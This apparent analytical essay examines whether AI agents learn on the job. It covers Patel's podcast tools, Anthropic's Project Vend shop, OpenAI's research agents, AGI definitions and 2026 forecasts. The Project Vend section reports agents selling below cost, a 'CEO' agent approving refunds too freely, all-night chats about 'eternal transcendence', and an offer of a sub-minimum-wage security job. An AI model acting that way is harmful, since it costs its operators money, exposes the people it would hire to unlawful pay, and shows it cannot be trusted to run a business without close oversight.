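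The bank pays for a settling-in period for every analyst it hires, but it has to connect an agent's data and permissions only once for each kind of role. Any number of copies can then use them.

### A hundred hours of podcast tools

Records of AI systems in use can show whether they improve once they are in place. They're much less good at showing why.

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) estimates that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast. He wanted models to tidy up automatic transcripts, find clips worth posting and help write essays. These are short, text-in, text-out tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten.

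The bigger problem for Patel was that the tools stayed at five. Repeatedly adjusting their instructions brought nothing like the improvement he saw in human employees. His editors had noticed many small things for themselves, including what the audience liked and what excited him. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it because the model didn't learn his preferences.

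He had similar trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It often undid an improvement that had taken hard work to find, because the session summary had left out the reason for it. The searchable records in newer versions of Codex should make this less common.

This is one person's account of mid-2025 models, with scores he gave from memory. A hundred hours is two and a half working weeks, and an editor might not have scored much above five out of ten after so short a time with one client. The account is still good evidence of a flat learning curve, because he was trying hard to make the tools improve and had capable editors to compare them with.

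The Bridgewater result suggests that Patel could partly fix this by fine-tuning a model on thousands of his editors' past choices, if he had that many on record. The model might then start at seven out of ten, but it wouldn't improve from his comments the following week unless someone trained it again.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's shop is a better-documented case, and its results did improve. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius for the role, ran a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, helped set it up. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, also titled *Project Vend*, lists Claudius's tools, including web search, a way to talk to customers and a tool for keeping notes, which let it record its own lessons from the start.

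The model running the shop lost money. Staff talked it into giving discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes, which were popular in the office, well below cost. By December 2025, when Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report, on phase two, the shop had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London.

In between, Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the original model. Engineers had also given Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. A separate agent took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise, and many of those products made a decent profit.

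Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. In phase one, it had quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date as soon as anyone asked for something. Staff then rewrote its instructions so that it checked both with its research tools first. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which seems right, but here the staff drew the lesson and wrote it down for the agent.

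Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic created a chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", but stopped after staff wrote firmer instructions.

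Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for bargains, so an agent that had learned nothing could still have made more money.

It is hard to trace any of the improvement to Claudius's own experience. Its customer records and notes may have helped, but Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with and without them. The agents did respond to correction at the time. When a staff member proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Cash then cancelled the plan. Testing whether the agents had learned this would have required someone to propose a similar contract months later.

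Separating the possible causes would take eight shops, one for each combination of old or new model, old or new tools and instructions, and saved or erased records. A simulation could do this cheaply, though Anthropic says simulations are limited in how well they predict what happens with real customers. Newer models and the engineers' changes probably explain most of the improvement, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

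Claudius was still easy to fool at the end of phase two. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The largest record comes from OpenAI, where researchers give much of their own work to coding agents. In early September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published more figures under the same main title on November 18.

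EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

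So even by the better October figure, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks were unfinished or needed help. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim about an intern, because an intern works under direction. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. The effect could be large. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, while monitoring grew from 10% of the work in March to 40% in October (invented shares). Overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who learn what agents are good at will shift work in this direction, and part of the higher score would then come from the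 researchers' experience.

Better models must explain a good part of the rise, though. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.4 to the much stronger GPT-6 Astra over roughly this period, and Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement in public models on fixed sets of tasks, where no researcher was choosing what to delegate. The harness also changed, which OpenAI mentions as one possible reason why the value of the agents' daily use rose.

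The agents seem to cope well with local knowledge. OpenAI's staff say the agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, which no public text describes in detail. Fewer researchers now come to the sessions where other teams offer such help, and one team has stopped holding them. An agent could fix these problems by reading the company's code and error messages each time, without remembering anything from the last problem. Whether it remembers or rereads makes little difference to the researcher who needs a fix.

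Researchers are less impressed by the agents' judgement. In interviews summarised by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), they criticised the agents' sense of what is worth pursuing and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people, but that Codex had helped generate important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells the agents, but the result suggests that they still find the agents very useful.

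Other developers' records have similar limits. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but Claude supplied some of the ratings. In an outside check, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks (range 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the estimate had no comparison group working without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

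None of these figures comes from following one agent through a series of assignments. OpenAI could probably get closer with its existing logs by comparing agents' success on their first and twentieth tasks in projects where the model and harness stayed the same. It would also have to rerun some of the later tasks without the agent's saved notes, because the researcher will have learned to write better instructions by the twentieth task.

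## How the two abilities are confused in arguments about AGI

OpenAI's researchers find their agents very useful, although nobody has shown that an agent gets better at research with experience. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI as capable as a person at almost any mental task. Whether such agents are close to AGI depends partly on whether the definition requires good work or fast learning. Many arguments about AGI use evidence of one ability to draw conclusions about the other.

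### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Co-founders Brockman and Sutskever gave nearly the same definition in *The OpenAI Mission* when the company changed its legal structure. This is a standard of job performance, regardless of how a system acquired its skill, so a developer could in principle meet it by training one system in advance on every valuable job.

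ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system trained on every existing job would fail this standard if it needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a new one. A system that learns quickly but has no work experience could meet the standard and still be useless to an employer at first.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They score it on ten components drawn from a century of research on human ability tests, each worth 10% of the total. At least two of the components involve learning. On-the-spot reasoning is the ability to solve new problems, and long-term memory storage is the ability to keep what one has recently learned. To test storage, an examiner might ask the AI to format a balance sheet to a standard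 they had discussed earlier that week. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for reasoning, but both models scored zero for storage.

An AI could therefore reach 90% and remember nothing from one day to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that the total score can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores.

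They also regard very long inputs and document searches as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide the lack of lasting memory. An employer has less reason to mind these workarounds if the work improves. A current agent that keeps notes would presumably remember the balance-sheet standard, so the zero describes 2025 models better than 2026 agents.

One system can do fairly well by one definition of AGI and badly by another. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 for work on a computer, and OpenAI's *Prezantojmë GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists coding, spreadsheets and operating software among the model's strengths. But ARC Prize gave it a score of 0.43% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score on those games with the provider adapter, but it still failed most of the office tasks on AutomationBench.

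### Good work as proof of a general learner

When a person does a job well, we can usually infer that they learn well, because nobody has time for millions of practice attempts. A student who passes a law exam after three years must have learned fairly quickly. We can't conclude the same about a model without knowing how much practice it had, which developers rarely publish.

AI companies are betting that enough practice will produce a general learner. In a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Dwarkesh Patel describes the hope that training on millions of tasks in thousands of RL environments will teach models general skills, such as making progress on a vague assignment for weeks despite mistakes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects scaling to be enough. The publication Transformer quotes his prediction that it will yield something "indistinguishable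 from how humans do it, for free".

A simpler explanation for the success of current models is that developers pay specialists for worked examples and train the models on them. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this training to the old "expert systems", for which programmers turned specialists' reasoning into code. A model trained this way can do good work on similar tasks whether or not it would learn a different job quickly.

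Patel also cites open models as evidence, which Epoch AI had put only about four months behind the best closed ones. In the June Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, he argues that rivals can copy a developer's data by collecting answers from its public models, but can't copy its training tricks that way. That rivals catch up so quickly therefore suggests that data drives most progress. The evidence is suggestive at best, because rivals can also rediscover the tricks or hire people who know them.

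Good work is stronger evidence of good learning when the work is more varied. If one system held hundreds of different jobs for a year each, at firms whose records its developer had never seen, and did as well as experienced staff, preparation could hardly explain all of its success. Most jobs depend partly on local knowledge, so OpenAI's definition of AGI may require fast learning in practice even though it doesn't mention learning. But no existing test of finished work covers anything like this range of jobs.

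### If human-like learners are near, why train skills in beforehand?

Patel based an argument about when AGI will arrive on the developers' spending. He says that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make it pointless to build environments that teach them Excel, or they won't, and AGI isn't close. He points out that people don't practice using every program they might one day need.

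Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay raised two objections. The first was that a developer might buy examples from bankers just to sell a specialised product to banks, so the purchase would be weak evidence of how it expects to reach AGI. The second was that practice in many different environments might teach a model how to learn, in which case training skills into it beforehand would be a route to a human-like learner. Lambert, commenting on a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, doubted that the developers have such definite plans. He thinks they push current methods as far as they can and work out later what to sell.

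Patel had anticipated another reply, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for skills like using web browsers and similar tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The objection about products seems to defeat the dilemma. A developer that expects a human-like learner in three years still has customers and rivals until then. If $1 billion of environments brings in $1.5 billion of extra profit before 2029, they are worth buying even if everyone involved knows they will be worthless after that. The spending is good evidence that current models don't pick up these skills cheaply, but weak evidence about models three years from now.

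Researchers could test whether practice teaches models to learn. One of Patel's readers proposed checking whether models with more of this training pick up new tasks faster in use. A developer could train copies of one model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 environments, then compare how much each improves over the same series of unfamiliar tasks. Comparing released models is a poor substitute because they also differ in size, data and harness.

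Patel takes a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as a hint that such training transfers poorly. Amodei told him that a model trained on short inputs may do worse when users give it long ones. Patel asks how skill will carry over from office tasks to building a company if it doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because coping with a longer input is a different problem from applying a skill to a new subject.

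### Does slow learning mean little economic effect?

Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reproduces a thread in which Patel rejects the idea that existing systems would transform the economy even if AI progress stopped. Patel thinks large companies haven't rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour from the models, not because their managers are stodgy.

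Patel's best example is a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed why the biologist is valuable. She needs only a few remarks to learn how to read slides that another laboratory prepares differently, or to learn next week's small task, whereas training a model separately for each would cost more than it saved.

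He also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy right away and expects AGI to do the same. If so, slow adoption would suggest that models lack something people have. But firms already have contracts, logins and managers ready for a new person, and many have to create the equivalents for an AI agent. Slow adoption therefore results from both weak ability and the lack of these arrangements.

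The most direct reply came from Greenblatt, in the comments on Patel's 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thought something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding models back on many useful tasks, probably most. They couldn't match a programmer given three hours, usually because they were bad at working independently or got confused. Better preparation can fix such problems. METR's time horizons have risen since then, which supports him because the agents start each task with no experience of the project.

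The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view, and Transformer quotes him as saying that models without continual learning could still have a "transformational impact". Patel's position was less extreme than what people infer from it. In December 2025 he expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. He mainly denied that AI could replace whole jobs, and by June 2026 he saw "enormous value" in training models on tasks that many employers share.

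### When wasteful training pays

The value of shared tasks comes from spreading one training cost over many uses. Suppose it costs $10,000 to train a person to write a certain kind of report, and a thousand times as much, $10 million, to train an AI system. The person then costs $27 per report, including a share of the training, and the system costs $3 to run. Each report by the AI saves $24, so the training pays for itself after

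$10,000,000 / $24 ≈ 417,000 reports

If firms need five million of these reports, training adds only $2 to each, and the AI's total is $5 against the person's $27.

Now suppose that one firm has its own kind of report and needs 2,000 a year. If the format lasts five years, the same training adds $1,000 to the cost of each of 10,000 reports. The training would pay for itself only if it cost less than 10,000 × $24 = $240,000, or 24 times what it costs to train a person. If the format changes every year, the limit is $48,000, or about five times the cost of training a person. Being a thousand times less efficient than a person therefore rules the AI out for this firm, though it hardly matters in the previous case.

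Patel compares a model to someone who has to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, because they could work on only one project at a time, but a model that needs the same training can apply what it learned across billions of sessions.

A firm may have too little data to train an AI for an unusual role, even if it can afford the training. If a person learns the firm's report format from 200 reports and the AI needs a thousand times as many, the firm would have to write reports for a century to supply all 200,000.

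Other roles offer even less to practise on. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning at work, Patel asks how a developer could train a model to win court cases or elections. Each attempt takes months, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech mattered. He says these tasks lack "grindability", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt an identical task in parallel. He also uses the idea to explain why models were slow to master ordinary websites. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots practising its checkout. Developers can get around this by building a copy of the website, which they can't do with an electorate.

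Most jobs require both skills that are common across workplaces and skills specific to one workplace. AI systems can easily pick up some of the specific skills through notes and in-context learning, and Bridgewater found that fine-tuning on its own staff's judgements could add more. Patel and his critics disagree mainly about how much of a typical job's value depends on the skills these methods miss, and nobody has measured this.

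### How hard is learning on the job?

According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. This is compatible with the definition he had written with Brockman, because someone can define AGI by the work it does and still believe that only a system that learns well will ever do enough work to qualify.

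Amodei was more optimistic. In August 2025 he said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer's report of these remarks gives no evidence for either.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the field has gone wrong at a more basic level. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual. Under their "big world hypothesis", the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can have only an approximate picture of it and has to keep updating that picture. If they are right, no amount of training before release will be enough. They also call developers' reliance on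 synthetic data "a big mistake".

The hypothesis is hard to dispute for the world as a whole, but a single job may involve only a small and fairly stable part of it. An expenses clerk handles new receipts and occasional rule changes, but has much less to relearn than a company's founder. Sutton also estimates, from impression rather than measurement, that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He calls forgetting "totally curable" with an algorithm he helped to develop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they have a commercial interest in the question, as Amodei and Sutskever do.

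Some of this disagreement comes from using one phrase for two abilities. A model with a very long memory could take in months of work with little loss of quality, but that wouldn't solve the "first day on the job" problem, which is how to become good at obscure tasks that nobody trained the model for. A model with a perfect record of six months in the biologist's laboratory could look up every dot she had labelled, but it might still be bad at judging a new one, and might need RL on that laboratory's slides to improve.

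Long memory is probably the easier of the two abilities to develop, and developers may well call it continual learning when they release it. If the first-day problem remained, the release might add only modest revenue and do little to bring AGI closer. Amodei's optimism is much easier to defend for memory than for the deeper skill needed to solve the first-day problem.

### Unfamiliar games and low job scores

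Much of the press treated Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign of general ability, and general ability suggests readiness for work. ARC Prize itself declined to call Astra an AGI. Patel also counts fast mastery of an unseen video game among the general measures of AI progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion from late November, Patel (2026) calls it one of the key ways people differ from current AI.

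This was already out of date for ARC Prize's games, where Astra had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level. Patel may have been thinking of commercial games, which can last many hours and require quick reactions. But in the same discussion he says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", even though it can solve famous mathematical problems.

Both observations can be true, because the games give quick, clear feedback, whereas a video editor has to work out over months what one audience enjoys, from signals as vague as how many people stopped watching. Astra's result removes one explanation for poor performance at work, that models can't discover unfamiliar rules from little experience. But an employer can't tell from it whether the model will remember those rules next month, or whether it can learn anything from a vague complaint.

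The opposite mistake is to treat poor performance at work as proof of weak learning. In December 2025, Patel noted that AI companies earned about a ten-thousandth of what the world's knowledge workers do, and concluded that models were nowhere near as capable as people. He linked the gap in earnings to the models' inability to pick up company-specific skills.

A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast page replied that models were far less useful to programmers in a chat window than inside Claude Code, which took serious engineering to build. Without such tools, the reader argued, Patel might have concluded that the models were useless for programming. Other professions may still lack equivalent software. The Remote Labor Index supports this reply, because many failures on it stemmed from corrupt files and missing design programs, which would have hindered a fast learner too.

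Low scores are evidence of weak learning only if the system had suitable tools and useful feedback and still failed to improve. Patel's hundred hours with his podcast tools are closer to such evidence than any revenue figure is.

### Could inefficient learners invent an efficient one?

Developers may not have to solve sample efficiency themselves. Patel says they plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve it. The cost argument supports this plan because developers know AI research well, they hold the data on it, and a single success would benefit every later model.

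In December 2025, Patel called the plan "super implausible" and likened it to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He argued that the automated researcher would have to discover an algorithm people had sought for most of a century, without a child's ability to learn.

On November 13, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from school competitions, but by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

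Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that these systems show very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields, but he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand, whereas an AI company mainly wants better models and doesn't need a theory of why they are better. It can also check progress easily, for example by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Persistence and wide reading may achieve a lot under those conditions. Patel describes Douglas's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

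Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks that take a few hours, which agents increasingly complete. This argument is about job performance and doesn't require the agents to learn quickly.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes the plan in most detail. First, training makes AIs good enough at AI research that a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. These AIs still learn inefficiently, but they are fast, numerous and knowledgeable. They speed up research until they find an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as a person. That algorithm then learns ordinary jobs.

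The last step depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. The AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. An algorithm developed on digital tasks might therefore work on real jobs too. Forethought suggests collecting the data by having 1,000 people in each occupation record their work for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person who has them. Some firms would also refuse to share the knowledge that gives them an advantage.

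Patel's joke was unfair to this plan, because a researcher doesn't need to have the ability it is trying to create. Evolution produced human learning with no understanding of it, and engineers who can't fly build aircraft. The plan depends on whether an inefficient learner can do the research.

Forethought itself gives reasons for doubt. Models understand today's methods because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so later models may use the new method less well than the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AIs could write the material themselves, but that would take time and computing power. Developers would also reach a point where human experts had no better examples to sell, and AIs would have to produce their own. Forethought would be surprised if these problems together more than doubled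 the length of the acceleration.

It expresses less confidence about reaching that stage. If RL practice transfers poorly, developers may need special training data for most parts of research, including judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Few records of that judgement exist, and OpenAI's researchers still complain that their agents lack it.

Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel answers in the November discussion, argues that the hardest part is turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game. Patel replies that good measures exist. He suggests, for example, testing how quickly a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. His reply is stronger for sample efficiency than for AGI as a whole, because a developer can fix the training text at 100 million words, as BabyLM does, and see which method learns most from it. Such runs are cheap and repeatable,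 so the problem is unusually well suited to trial and error. Yang and colleagues' automated system has already done research of this kind, though its lead was tiny. A method that wins on 100 million words may also fail in a frontier model.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Another objection is that an efficient learner still needs relevant data. If nobody has recorded why some negotiations succeed, a better algorithm running in a data centre can't work out the reasons. Forethought's recordings would partly answer this objection, but only for work where video and screen recordings show what matters.

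Greenblatt had also expected AI to automate AI research while it still learned less efficiently than the best humans. He estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10^23 computing operations, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. A model that learned as efficiently as a person, with the same computing per example, could therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once.

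If so, an AI that can take over AI research and an AI that can do everyone's job are separate milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them "Superhuman AI Researcher" and "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", using the AI Futures Project's terms. He expects the first to lead quickly to the second. A forecaster who doubts that AI research will produce an efficient learner could accept that the first milestone will be reached and still expect a long wait for the second.

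### The predictions and what happened in 2026

| Who and when | Prediction | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, for 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | Not in the sense of lasting, individual learning from small amounts of experience |
| Patel, December 2025 | Progress on continual learning in 2026, but human level only after another 5 to 10 years | The first part was roughly right; the second is open |
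| Patel, December 2025 | A system without basic learning abilities is very unlikely to automate AI research and find the algorithm for AGI | He has abandoned this view |
| A writer of the AI 2027 scenario, 2025 | A 50% chance of flexible learning in use by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Patel, June 2026 | More demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026 | Open |

Douglas's prediction is the hardest to score, because "satisfying" could mean many things. Agents with saved experience improved over series of tasks, but the best average gain on *Continual Learning Bench* was about a quarter of the possible gain, and notes sometimes made agents worse. Cursor's frequent updates came earlier than those in the AI 2027 scenario. In a comment on the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the scenario's writer summarised it as having weekly and eventually daily updates only in 2027. But Cursor's updates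 pool the experience of many users, and nobody has yet shown that a frontier model can learn one person's job this way.

The year's results are also evidence that slow learners can become much more useful. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4% to almost 16% between February and July. Better tools and larger budgets explain part of the rise, but none of it required learning on the job.

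Patel still holds his original view of on-the-job learning. When a reader with a day job objected that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described, Patel agreed that AI remains worse than people at almost everything and that its weak learning makes it less productive. But he no longer believes this weakness will prevent AI from automating AI research. He now expects narrow skill at research to lead to general ability later, including the ability to edit his videos.

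People who have followed the same evidence disagree widely about AI timelines. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any computer game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
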